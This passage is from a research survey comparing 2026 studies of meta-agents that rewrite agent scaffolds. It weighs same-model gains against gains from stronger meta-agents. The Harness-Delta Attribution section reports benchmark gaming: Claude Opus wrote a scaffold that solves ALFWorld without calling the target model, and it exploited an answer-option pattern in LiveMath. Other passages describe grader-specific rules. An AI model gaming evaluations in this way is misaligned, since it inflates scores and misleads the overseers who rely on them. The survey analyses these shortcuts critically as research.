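A weak model can probably write a reminder to run the tests, but not a long program that solves the tasks by itself. So whether a search needs a stronger meta-agent depends partly on what its edits contain. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models improve their own scaffolds for fixing software bugs, then checked which mistakes the edits prevented. They also repeated one search with a weaker and a stronger meta-agent, and the results hardly differed.

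### How the loop turns failures into edits

The bugs come from Multi-SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from projects in eight programming languages. Yang and colleagues ran a separate search for each language and model, 24 in all, with 20 tasks and three rounds per search. In each search, the same model was both meta-agent and target agent.

The seed scaffold has only a two-sentence system prompt, the task, instructions for submitting a fix and one tool for running commands. It includes no advice about testing or compiling. The meta-agent can rewrite the prompts, keep about a dozen short lessons in a memory file and add tools. It can also write hooks, small programs that run during an attempt and can send the target agent a message.

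A round goes like this:

1. The target agent attempts the 20 tasks, and the grader runs the benchmark's hidden tests on each fix.
2. Ordinary code puts each failure into one of seven categories. For example, the agent may have run out of steps, never built the project, or changed test files in a way that stopped the hidden tests from running.
3. The model investigates each failure, using the log, the submitted code and the grader's record, and writes down the probable cause.
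4. As meta-agent, it reads these diagnoses along with a table that suggests which part of the scaffold to edit for each type of failure. It can ignore the suggestion.
5. It writes an edit, names the tasks that the edit should fix and lists any that it might break.
6. The next round tests the prediction. The system keeps the version with the best score, after a penalty for breaking tasks that the previous best version solved.

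The predictions follow *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which describes a loop that undoes an edit if the next round's results don't support it.

In its search on C++, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 began by solving 10% of the search tasks. In 16 of its 18 failures, it had added its own tests to the project's test files. Its repair was often correct, but the grader's tests conflicted with the added ones, so no tests ran and the attempt scored zero. Haiku's first edit was a rule against changing test files, and the score rose to 62.5%. Its second was a hook that reminds the agent to run the failing test if it shows signs of submitting without having done so, and the score rose to 72.5%. A third edit didn't help, and the system dropped it.

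The predictions constrain the search only loosely. Haiku predicted that its first edit would fix 16 specific tasks. The record lists one success and four misses among them, but the system marked the prediction as confirmed because the overall score rose. The record must be incomplete, since a rise of that size on 20 tasks means that at least eight of the 16 improved.

### Large gains without a stronger model

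The next table gives the percentage of held-out tasks each model solved, first with the seed scaffold and then with the one it wrote for itself.

| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 2.9 → 82.9 | 24.3 → 54.3 | 22.9 → 28.6 |
| C++ | 12.9 → 87.1 | 34.3 → 65.7 | 22.9 → 27.1 |
| Rust | 11.1 → 72.2 | 18.5 → 35.2 | 24.1 → 20.4 |
| TypeScript | 34.6 → 86.5 | 44.2 → 63.5 | 46.2 → 44.2 |
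| C | 30.0 → 81.7 | 38.3 → 65.0 | 28.3 → 36.7 |
| JavaScript | 31.5 → 75.9 | 38.9 → 59.3 | 33.3 → 31.5 |
| Go | 13.0 → 37.0 | 18.5 → 33.3 | 22.2 → 22.2 |
| Python | 75.0 → 73.2 | 73.2 → 66.1 | 67.9 → 67.9 |

Excluding Python, Haiku gained an average of 55 points, DeepSeek 23 and GPT-5-mini 1.5. All are same-model gains, and Haiku's are among the largest in this field.

These gains look less remarkable beside those from mini-SWE-agent, a simple, widely used scaffold written by people. It gives Haiku 35 of those 55 points and DeepSeek 18 of its 23. Haiku's own scaffolds still beat mini-SWE-agent on all seven languages other than Python.

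The tests were also smaller than the paper's description suggests. The paper describes 50 held-out tasks per language with three attempts at each, but the scores in the table are consistent with 26 to 35 tasks and two attempts at each. Those numbers add up exactly to the 2,820 test attempts listed in the paper's account of computing costs. Haiku's gains are still large enough to be convincing, but some of DeepSeek's, such as those on Rust and Go, are only about twice their standard error.

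Two groups of searches produced no clear gain. One was the Python searches, where all three models already solved around 70% of the tasks with the seed. Yang and colleagues found easily preventable mistakes in only 5.6% of the Python attempts, the lowest rate of any language, so the usual rules had little to correct.

The other is GPT-5-mini, in every language. Yang and colleagues think it rarely made those mistakes either, and mostly failed because it looked in the wrong part of the code or wrote the wrong fix. But GPT-5-mini also wrote its own edits, so it may have been a poor meta-agent. The results with mini-SWE-agent mostly support Yang and colleagues' explanation, because that scaffold raised GPT-5-mini's average by only about 3 points outside Python, although it beat GPT-5-mini's own scaffold by 10 points on C. Running GPT-5-mini in the scaffolds Haiku wrote would have been a better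 test.

### Three meta-agents on Go

Yang and colleagues tested whether a stronger meta-agent would have helped. They changed the model that wrote the edits and kept DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the target agent on Go.

| Meta-agent | DeepSeek's score on Go | Gain over the seed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed scaffold) | 18.5% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (same model) | 33.3% | +14.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (weaker) | 34.2% | +15.7 |
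| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (stronger) | 35.6% | +17.1 |

When DeepSeek wrote its own edits, the gain was 14.8 points, and having Sonnet write them added only 2.3 more. Edits by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that the paper calls "ultra-weak", produced a slightly larger gain than DeepSeek's own.

This is a direct but weak test of the question. The same-model gain has a standard error of 7.5 points. If the difference between two finished scaffolds is about as uncertain, Sonnet's true advantage could be anywhere from −12 to +17 points. The upper end is larger than the whole same-model gain. Each meta-agent also ran only one search, so the range doesn't account for variation between searches.

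Go was also an unlikely language in which to find a benefit from a stronger meta-agent. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues condensed the lessons from all the languages into ten general rules that include no commands or file types. With these rules, DeepSeek scored about 34.5% on Go, roughly what it scored with the scaffolds from each of the three meta-agents. On Java, C++ and TypeScript, the rules recovered only 48% to 68% of the gain from DeepSeek's own scaffolds. The rest of the gain seemed to depend on details such as build commands and test tools, so a stronger model's knowledge would be more likely to matter in those languages.

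Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from how their loop sorts failures and tests predictions, once the meta-agent is capable enough to follow the process. They acknowledge that they never tested the parts of the loop separately. The rerun suggests that Sonnet's extra ability wasn't necessary on Go, but it can't show why, because all three meta-agents had the same loop.

Their explanation is still plausible, especially for the most common mistake. The researchers had already written code to detect when a change to a test file stopped the hidden tests from running, and the fix suggested in their table is to add a rule about what the agent may touch or how it should check its work. GPT-OSS-20B had to write the rule, but the researchers had done much of the diagnosis. If that is why it kept up with Sonnet, some of the knowledge in its scaffold came from them. Repeating the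 rerun with raw logs and no categories would show how much a weak meta-agent depends on this help.

Results from a much less structured search support the same conclusion. *FreeEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lets the meta-agent decide which tasks to run, how often to repeat them and when to stop. The meta-agent follows a page of written instructions, which another copy of the model improves by running whole searches with them. The target agent handles banking enquiries and runs on Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 33.3% of the held-out tasks with its original scaffold, 32.2% after a search by Haiku 4.5, 47.1% after one by Sonnet 4.6 and 51.7% after one by Opus 4.8.

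So Haiku, which improved its own score by 55 points in the structured loop, produced no gain here. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the tasks differ and Opus 4.8 may be much harder to improve than Haiku. Kong and colleagues also removed much more than the sorting of failures. The ranking, which put Sonnet 4.6 ahead of the larger Opus 4.6, is also unreliable because it rests on 29 held-out tasks and one search per model.

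### What the rules say

Yang and colleagues print the full list of lessons that Haiku wrote for C++ and for Go. Three of them appear in both lists in slightly different words:

- Leave test files alone, because the grader adds its own tests and a conflict means a score of zero.
- Find the bug by starting from the failing test's output, and don't rely only on the description of the issue.
- Make sure that the code compiles before submitting it.

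Other lessons apply to only one language. For Go, Haiku noted that new files must be registered with the version-control system or they'll be missing from the submission. Lessons that name a particular command, file pattern or convention make up between 18% and 40% of each scaffold.

None of this seems to need an exceptional model, and the lessons carry over fairly well to other languages. Yang and colleagues tried each scaffold that DeepSeek had written for five languages on the other four. The borrowed scaffold helped in 18 of the 20 cases, and on average it achieved 63% of the gain from the scaffold written for that language.

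The worst result came from using a JavaScript scaffold on TypeScript tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the scaffold's lack of a rule about compiling, which JavaScript doesn't need. But the seed has no such rule either, and DeepSeek solved 44.2% of TypeScript tasks with it. Yang and colleagues' figures imply that DeepSeek solved almost none with the JavaScript scaffold, so that scaffold probably broke something more basic, such as the way the agent submits its work.

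### Most of the gain came from one mistake

Yang and colleagues then looked at the held-out tasks that a model solved more often with its final scaffold than with the seed. There were 256 of these, counting a task separately for each model. In 88% of them, the earlier attempts had contained a mistake that a simple program can detect:

| Target agent | Tasks recovered | Had edited test files | Had broken the build in some other way | Neither |
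|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142 | 94% | 1% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81 | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33 | 21% | 27% | 52% |
| All three | 256 | 81% | 7% | 12% |

The figures show that the mistake was present, but it may not have caused every failure, because an agent can edit a test file and also write a bad fix. Still, the jump on C++ after Haiku's first edit suggests that it often did. Across the 24 searches, models also gained more where they had made these mistakes more often ($r = 0.81$).

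According to the paper, the main mistake varies by language, and in C++, 70% of the detected mistakes were changes that didn't compile. This is hard to reconcile with Haiku's own C++ search, where 16 of 18 failures involved edited test files. Conflicting test files can stop a C++ project from building, so some of the changes in that 70% may also have been edits to test files.

The rule against editing test files is mostly knowledge about the grader. Outside the benchmark, programmers often add a test when they fix a bug, and on many projects they are expected to. On the benchmark, doing so ruins a correct fix because the grader later adds hidden tests to the same files. Yang and colleagues accept that part of the gain reflects the scaffold's knowledge of the grading procedure, so a developer who used Haiku's scaffold on an ordinary project should expect much less than 55 points.

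The information came from Haiku's own failures and the grader's records, so the gain isn't distillation, and it passes both the origin and the substitution test. But a model that learns not to invalidate its own submissions hasn't become much better at fixing bugs. Yang and colleagues make the same point and report no case in which the new scaffold enabled a repair that the model couldn't otherwise have written.

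### Recalling good practice or learning something new

If the edits are mostly standard advice, the loop may only be reminding models of what they already know. Yang and colleagues tested this by planting an obstacle in the programming environment. When the agent ran the failing test, the error message named an unusual remedy, which the grader also required. General advice, such as running the tests or keeping changes small, could not overcome the obstacle. A useful scaffold would record the remedy so later attempts could apply it immediately.

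The loop never recorded it. Instead it wrote its usual advice about checking the work, and the score fell from 78.3% to 76.1%. In a second version, which made the error text more visible, the score fell from 76.1% to 71.7%. Yang and colleagues conclude that their loop is good at recall, which means recognising a familiar kind of failure and adding the standard rule against it. They found no evidence of discovery, which would mean learning a new fact about its environment.

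The distinction is useful, but the loop may have had little to gain from learning the fact in this experiment. The agent already succeeded more than three quarters of the time before any edits, so it could usually get past the obstacle by reading the error message during the attempt. Recording the remedy would then have saved some steps without fixing many failures. The changes in score are also small enough to be noise.

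Other loops have recorded facts of this kind, such as the upload tool that Gemini 3.1 Pro noted for Qwen in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*. Recording them may have taken a stronger meta-agent, or those failures may just have been more frequent and harder to get past. Yang and colleagues didn't vary the meta-agent in their test, so we can't tell from it whether Sonnet would have recorded the remedy.

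Their loop rarely wrote new tools either. Haiku scored 9.3% after the search when they gave it a ready-made tool for finding duplicated code, compared with 22.2% without the tool. They think the tool took up steps and attention that the agent would have spent on more useful habits.

### Are scaffold edits just good housekeeping?

Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) write in *SIA* that scaffold edits across the field "concentrate on software-engineering hygiene", such as reading the model's output correctly and retrying after errors, and rarely supply reasoning about the subject matter that the model couldn't have produced with some prompt. They present this as a recurring observation in work such as ADAS, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Meta-Harness, but they don't count or classify any edits from those searches.

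Their own evidence is three tasks, described in a few paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited a scaffold for gpt-oss-120b until progress stalled, then switched to training that model's weights. The edits fit the claim on the first task, speeding up a program for graphics chips. Sonnet added code that passes on compiler errors and measures running time, and the program became only 1.14 times as fast. On a cell biology problem, Sonnet wrote code to try different settings of an existing method, and the quality score rose from 0.048 to 0.241.

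The third task, choosing the right criminal charge for a Chinese court case from 191 options, contradicts the claim. Sonnet rebuilt the scaffold around a conventional text classifier, which counts short sequences of characters and learns from labelled cases which charges they indicate. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0%. The paper calls this a software-engineering improvement, but training the classifier on case descriptions gave the scaffold a good deal of legal pattern recognition it didn't have before.

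The classifier got that knowledge from the labelled cases. Sonnet proposed using a classifier and wrote the code for it. This is a standard technique that gpt-oss-120b might well have proposed too, but Hebbar and colleagues report no run in which gpt-oss-120b edited its own scaffold.

They also argue that training the weights adds knowledge that no scaffold edit can add. On the biology task, the trained model added two lines that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones, and the score rose to 0.289. Sonnet never proposed those lines, but it could easily have written them, so the example shows only that the scaffold search missed an easy improvement.

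*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives better support for the claim. Its search raised GPT-5.5 from 75.5% to 83.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and added seven skills to the scaffold. All seven are about checking the work, and none adds knowledge of a particular subject. Examples include working out what the task's checker will require, inspecting the output file, and relying on the results of real commands instead of assumptions.

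Zhang and colleagues call this exploratory because they didn't remove the skills one at a time to see which mattered. The skills' general wording doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 could have found them alone. On tasks the agent never solved, the search could use a successful attempt by a stronger solver, so a rule about checking may have come from another model.

### When a strong meta-agent writes down what it knows

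A search can produce very different edits when the meta-agent may rewrite the whole program and the benchmark is predictable. GPT-5.5's solvers for the theory-of-mind questions were one example. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found more. They split the gain on the search tasks, $\Delta S$, into three parts:

$$\Delta S = O + T + G.$$

$O$ is how much the score falls when the shortcuts found in the scaffold, such as fixed answers or rules that work only on that benchmark, are disabled. $T$ is what the seed scaffold gains from the same amount of extra computation. $G$ is the rest, which is an upper limit on general improvement because some shortcuts may have been missed.

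Of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method examined, 21 had a statistically significant gain. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

The most extreme case comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a scaffold for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny model that had solved none of the search tasks. The scaffold is a 503-line program that solves all of them and never calls Qwen. It includes a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of household objects, and recipes such as using the fridge to cool something.

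The scaffolds that Opus wrote for ALFWorld also scored almost perfectly on held-out tasks, including types of chore that Ding and colleagues had kept out of the search. Opus can't have learned about those from the logs. Ding and colleagues suspect that it already knew the benchmark, and call the result "distillation of benchmark-specific knowledge from a stronger proposer". This is some of the clearest evidence that a meta-agent can write its own knowledge into a scaffold. Ding and colleagues didn't try Qwen as its own meta-agent, but a model that can't do the chores seems unlikely to write a program that does them all.

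Shortcuts don't always come from a stronger model. LiveMath is a set of multiple-choice questions on research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option says that another answer is correct but that a stronger result can be proved, and this option is right every time. Opus found the pattern when it edited its own scaffold with the method from *Agentic Harness Engineering*. It gained 48.6 points, all of which Ding and colleagues attribute to the shortcut. The held-out questions contain the same pattern, so testing on them doesn't expose the shortcut. Using a scaffold that Opus wrote for it, Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

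Ding and colleagues found few shortcuts on SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks are most like those of Yang and colleagues. Opus used the Meta-Harness method to write scaffolds for four Qwen models, and shortcuts explained 23% of the gain for one model and none for the other three. But on held-out tasks, two of the four models did worse with their new scaffolds than with the seed, even though all of their gain had counted as possible general improvement. For at least those two models, much of the gain was probably luck on the search tasks.

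## Why do the reruns disagree?

A stronger meta-agent doubled the weak model's gain on the theory-of-mind questions but made almost no difference on GitHub issues and Go bugs. However, these experiments also differed in many ways besides the models.

| Study | Target agent | Meta-agents compared | What the meta-agent could edit | Feedback and selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Same model as the meta-agent | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral | The whole improver program | Scores without logs; the best new candidate always replaces the old version | Mean score rose with GPT-4 and fell with the other two |
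| *AI4AI at Test-Time* | GPT-5.4-mini | Eight models, including GPT-5.4-mini | The whole scaffold | Practice questions with answers; the meta-agent decides when to stop | +19.3 points from its own scaffolds, +38.7 from GPT-5.5's |
| Lin and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B | Seven models, from Qwen3.5-9B to Opus 4.6 | Skills; on one benchmark also the prompt and memory | Logs, scores and the grader's comments; every edit goes in | Best and worst at most 3.1 points apart on any benchmark |
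| *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Go | GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek itself, Sonnet 4.6 | Prompts, short lessons, tools and hooks | Logs, with failures already sorted by type; the best-scoring version stays | +15.7, +14.8 and +17.1 points |

Some of the conflict may be noise, because the Go comparison was too small to rule out a large advantage for Sonnet. The Self-Taught Optimizer doesn't really conflict with the others, because GPT-3.5 never had GPT-4's help. The remaining gap, between the results of *AI4AI at Test-Time* and those of Lin and colleagues, is too large to put down to chance.

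Four differences might explain the disagreement: how hard it is to work out why the target agent fails, whether the search rejects bad edits, whether the edits are advice or working programs, and how much room the target agent has to improve. Each probably affects how much a search gains overall, but a factor can explain the disagreement only if it changes the stronger-model premium. Better feedback, for example, could add ten points for every meta-agent and leave the premium unchanged.

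A clean test of the diagnosis explanation, for example, would take four searches with one target model $f$: a stronger meta-agent $s$ and the target's own model, each with an easy and a hard diagnosis. The result would be

$$D = \big[\Delta(f,s)-\Delta(f,f)\big]_{\text{hard}} - \big[\Delta(f,s)-\Delta(f,f)\big]_{\text{easy}},$$

and a positive $D$ would mean that a stronger model's help matters more when the diagnosis is hard. No study described here has measured this with everything else held fixed, for any of the four explanations.

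### A weak model misreads its own mistake

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave four models an unusually hard diagnosis task. Each model started with a 49-line scaffold that could do little more than run commands. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks: command-line work, phone-app tasks in which new messages keep arriving (GAIA2), calculations from U.S. Treasury bulletins, customer service at a bank, and bug fixes in large codebases. The same model, running in the same scaffold, then read the complete records of these attempts and edited the scaffold's code.

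The model had to find the problems in those 60 records by itself, because nothing sorted the failures or summarised the logs. The search accepted any new version that ran without crashing and stayed within a limit on added lines. It never checked whether the new version scored better than the old one.

The table shows average scores on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks. The last column gives the change from the seed when the model ran in a scaffold built by engineers (Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models).

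| Model | Seed | After five rounds of its own edits | Change | Change with the engineers' scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | +5.3 | +5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | +5.0 | +3.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 | +8.3 |

Flash and Luna are the weaker models in their families. Flash's gain is within the margin of error, but Luna's loss of 9.23 points is well outside it. Xu ran the search three times with Sol, and the final scores were within a point of each other. Xu ran one search with each of the other three models, so another run with Luna might have gone better.

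Luna's ideas were sensible, and within two rounds all four models had added the same three features: cutting off very long outputs, limiting how long a command may run, and compaction, which shortens the conversation history before it gets too long for the model to read. But Luna's compaction was guaranteed to keep only the system prompt and the task description. In tasks where a user writes to the agent during the run, it could delete the user's request, which happened in 89 of the 100 test runs on GAIA2.

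After losing the request, the agent kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna read the records of these long runs and concluded that the agent was repeating itself needlessly, so it cut the history the agent kept even further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. By the end, 31% of test runs timed out, up from 6% with the seed.

Sol made a similar mistake in one of its three runs. Its compaction also deleted bank customers' requests, and the agent passed only one of the 11 test runs in which that happened. But Sol's version rarely triggered on the other four benchmarks, and Sol didn't keep tightening it. Luna's first edit introduced a common kind of bug, and most of the harm seems to have come from Luna misreading the results.

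Codex raised the score of Luna's model by 8.3 points, which shows that the model could benefit from a better scaffold. A better meta-agent could therefore have helped it a lot. There is no such evidence for Flash, which gained no more from Claude Code than from its own edits. Xu attributes part of Flash's small gain to faulty code, such as a bug that duplicated every tool result in the history. That may be right, but a scaffold without such bugs might not have done much better.

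### The same models with easier problems

Flash, the weaker GLM model, did much better when its failures were obvious. In a second stage, Sol and Flash each continued for two rounds on Claw-Eval, a benchmark that includes tasks with images and video. Almost all of these tasks timed out in Flash's first batch because its scaffold had no way to show the model an image. Flash added an image viewer in its next edit. On 34 held-out multimodal tasks, its score rose by 17.0 points, compared with 10.4 for Sol.

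But Flash also had more to gain, because Sol had already built an image viewer in the first stage. Over all 100 held-out Claw-Eval tasks, the two models gained only 2.8 and 2.5 points, which could be chance.

Some of Xu's early experiments are more useful because they include Luna. When Luna worked on command-line tasks alone, its held-out score rose from 51.7 to 62.1 in every search with at least two rounds. In a five-round search, this 10.3-point gain was similar to Sol's gains of 10.3 and 11.5 on the same schedule. But when the searches covered five kinds of task at once, Luna gained nothing on the command-line tasks, while Sol gained 18 points.

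This fits the idea that a weak model can improve its own scaffold when the diagnosis is simple enough. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the early searches ran every training task twice and used the highest reasoning effort, while the second setting used "high". Command-line tasks also have no user whose request the scaffold could lose, so Luna's worst mistake would have done less damage there.

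The results show that weak and strong models can differ greatly in what they gain from their own edits. But neither model edited the other's scaffold, so we can't tell how much of Luna's loss Sol's help would have prevented.

### A larger model as the reflector

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, did separate the two roles. They studied a simpler relative of agent design search, in which a model called the reflector writes instructions or lessons for a model called the generator. They tested all four pairings of the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in these roles. The three methods were GEPA, which rewrites a prompt and keeps several good versions; TF-GRPO, which compares several attempts at a question and stores the lessons; and ACE, the playbook method.

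The next table shows how much the 8B model gained over its starting prompt when it was its own reflector. In MiddleMatch, the model gets a list of names and has to identify which one comes between two others. IFBench tests whether it follows detailed instructions, MATH500 has competition maths problems, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several passages.

| Dataset | GEPA | TF-GRPO | ACE |
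|---|---|---|---|
| MiddleMatch | +12.5 | +6.5 | +4.7 |
| IFBench | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| MATH500 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −7.3 |
| HotpotQA | −1.5 | 0.0 | −3.3 |

The 32B reflector usually wrote better instructions than the 8B one for MiddleMatch and IFBench. On MATH500 and HotpotQA, where the 8B model's own lessons hadn't helped, the larger reflector didn't help either and sometimes did worse than the smaller one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say that a bigger reflector can cause larger gains but also larger losses.

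On MiddleMatch, GEPA raised the 8B model's score from 29.8 with the starting prompt to 42.3 when the model wrote its own instructions and 60.4 when the 32B model wrote them. That is a same-model gain of 12.5 points and a premium of 18.1. With the 32B model's instructions, the 8B model roughly matched the 32B model, which scored 60.7 when simply told to think step by step. The 60.4 is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 12.9, so the premium could easily be 10 points smaller or larger.

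A small reflector could also appear to help a large generator. On IFBench, the 32B model scored 39.1 with instructions that the 8B model had written using GEPA, compared with 33.5 with step-by-step prompting. But some of these gains come from the prompt that the method starts with. After GEPA, Gemma 4, another small model, beat its step-by-step score on IFBench by 6.9 points but scored 1.2 points lower than it had with GEPA's starting prompt. Ministral 3 finished 8.2 points above its step-by-step score, but the search contributed only 0.8 of those points. Comparing the results only with step-by-step prompting would have credited the meta-agent with gains that came from the starting prompt.

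The study also measured how varied the failures were. A language model described the cause of each failed attempt in one sentence, and the researchers calculated how much the descriptions differed in meaning. Across models, datasets and methods, more varied failures were associated with smaller gains ($r=-0.5$), even after the researchers controlled for dataset and starting score. Most of the variation came from the choice of dataset, so this is a correlation among a handful of benchmarks.

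MiddleMatch was where a stronger reflector clearly helped, yet its failures were the least varied because every question follows one template. If a stronger reflector mattered mainly when failures were hard to diagnose, it should have helped least on MiddleMatch.

A stronger meta-agent may help most when the problem is moderately hard to diagnose, so that it can find the fix and a weaker one can't, which would reconcile these results. On Go, all three meta-agents could write the necessary rules. On HotpotQA, neither reflector found reliable rules. On MuMA-ToM, GPT-5.5 found good ones and GPT-5.4-mini mostly didn't. But we know which tasks were moderately hard only from these same results. The explanation would be more convincing if someone first measured how hard each task was to diagnose, then used that to predict the stronger meta-agent's advantage.

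### Does more feedback close the gap?

Giving the meta-agent the correct answers should make diagnosis easier, which might help a weaker model catch up. *GDPevo* allows a rough check because it varies the feedback while keeping each model the same.

*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built 24 simulated business settings, like a sales department or a hospital's admissions office. Each has made-up rules, such as which sponsors get priority, that a model can't know in advance. Five training tasks each reveal some of the rules, and five test tasks combine them in new ways. The agent writes a skill based on the training tasks, and a fresh copy of the agent uses it on the test tasks.

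The table shows each model's test score without a skill and the points it gained from the skill it had written.

| Model | Score without a skill | Gain after seeing the correct answers | Gain after seeing only its own scores | Gain without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.6 | +16.4 | +8.6 | +4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.4 | +15.1 | +8.5 | +6.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1 | +14.0 | +9.4 | +4.8 |
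| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 43.6 | +5.2 | +3.6 | +2.6 |

In a controlled comparison, better feedback increased every model's total gain, but it also widened the gap between models. Opus gained 1.8 points more than DeepSeek with no feedback and 11.2 points more when the feedback included the answers. An answer shows what the result should have been, but the model still has to infer the rule behind it, so more informative feedback may just be more useful to a strong model.

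The feedback in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* was of a different kind because it already included the type of failure. Nobody has compared the two kinds of feedback using the same pair of meta-agents.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the skill-writing procedures built into four agent products with a single sentence that asks the model to summarise its experience as a skill. GPT-5.5 gained between 11.1 and 15.5 points, depending on the method, and DeepSeek gained between 4.3 and 5.5. The single sentence worked best for both models. With every method, GPT-5.5 gained 6 to 10 points more than DeepSeek, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method.

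They attribute this to the model's intelligence. But each model wrote its own skill and then used it, so DeepSeek may have been worse at writing the skill or at using it. Lin and colleagues had found that some weaker models hardly follow the skills they load.

One case study suggests that the problem was at least sometimes how the skill was written. On court administration, DeepSeek scored 73.9% when it redid the training tasks with the skill it had written, so it was evidently using the skill. On new cases it scored 39.8%, compared with 48.4% without any skill. It had turned details of the training cases into general policy. For example, it had seen some dates about 30 days apart and made 30 days the default deadline. The rules were right for the cases it had seen, but it had left out the conditions under which they applied.

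### Rejecting bad edits

If a search keeps only improvements, a poor meta-agent's bad proposals waste time and money but do no lasting harm. If a perfect filter had turned Luna's loss into no change, the gap between Luna's result and Sol's would have shrunk from about 14 points to 5. Filtering helps more when the meta-agent goes wrong more often, so it should help weaker models most. This is a good reason to expect filtering to reduce the premium.

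Strong models also need the filter. In its last edit of the second stage, Sol added a rule that ended a task as soon as the agent sent the user a message. One category of GAIA2 tasks requires the agent to keep working after its first message. Sol's agent solved 8 of the 20 held-out tasks in that category before the rule was added and none afterward. The batch Sol had read contained no task of that type, and no later round followed that could have revealed the mistake.

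The studies in the opening table only partly fit this explanation. The Self-Taught Optimizer had no fallback to the old version, and its weaker models got worse, as Luna did. Lin and colleagues' loop also accepted every edit, but its small models did nearly as well as Opus. The difference may come from how much damage an edit can do. A bad skill does nothing unless the target agent loads it, whereas a bad compaction rule affects every long run.

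Selecting by score also gives only limited protection against poor test results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose among the finished instructions by their scores on validation questions. With ACE, the 8B model gained more than 20 points on the IFBench validation questions but only 0.6 on the test. On MATH500, its test score fell by 7.3 points with ACE, even though its validation score had risen slightly.

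The best controlled evidence comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which lost nearly all of its SWE-bench gain when it had no archive of earlier agents to return to. Recovering from bad edits can therefore have a large effect on the total gain. The idea that it matters more for weak meta-agents than for strong ones is still a guess, because no one has run both kinds with and without a filter.

### Advice and working programs

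This explanation fits the difference between the two main experiments well. The choice of meta-agent mattered a lot in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, where the edits could be whole programs, but hardly at all in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where the edits were mostly advice.

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) compared three meta-agents that could edit a whole scaffold. The target agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and each meta-agent could test its work eight times. The search usually picked the version with the best validation score. The table gives average scores over three searches. GAIA requires several steps of research with tools, Retail is customer service for a shop, and SimpleQA has short factual questions whose answers the agent could look up in Wikipedia.

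| Meta-agent | GAIA | GPQA | MATH | Retail | SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed scaffold) | 7 | 60 | 87 | 38 | 61 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 62 | 88 | 55 | 74 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 51 | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 7 | 65 | 88 | 40 | 60 | 52 |

With the budget and target agent fixed, the average gain ranged from 2 to 9 points depending on the meta-agent, so the choice of meta-agent can matter when it is allowed to rewrite the program. It's less clear that the meta-agent's strength caused the difference. Opus beat the smaller Sonnet by only 2 points, and GPT-5.2-Codex did less well than one might expect of a specialist programming model. Codex 5.3 was similarly disappointing on the theory-of-mind questions. GPT-4.1 mini never edited its own scaffold, so the experiment doesn't provide the same-model gain needed to calculate a premium.

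When Ursekar and colleagues let Sonnet change only prompts, tool descriptions and settings, the average was 54, compared with 61 in the best setup that let it change everything. GEPA, which also changes only text, reached 54. Being able to write code probably accounts for most of the 7-point difference, though the better setup also gave Sonnet helpers to delegate work to and a library of agent designs.

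This is good evidence that code adds to the total gain. To test whether code affects the premium, the researchers would have needed to run a weaker meta-agent under the same two limits, but Sonnet was the only meta-agent they ran under the text-only limit.

The MiddleMatch results are a problem for this explanation. The reflectors there wrote only instructions, yet the small model still scored an extra 18 points with the larger one. Freedom to write programs may increase a strong model's advantage, but a strong model can have an advantage without it.

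### Room to improve

A target agent that can gain only two points can't show a ten-point premium. This limit probably hid differences between meta-agents in Lin and colleagues' SWE-bench runs.

Ursekar and colleagues directly tested how room for improvement affects the gains by starting searches from two scaffolds for the same job. The simple scaffold had four tools and a 25-line prompt, while the sophisticated one had six tools, a 140-line prompt and the ability to read PDFs and spreadsheets. On GAIA, the best searches added 11.5 points to the simple scaffold and 6.9 to the sophisticated one. On SimpleQA, they added 13.3 and 4.5 points, respectively.

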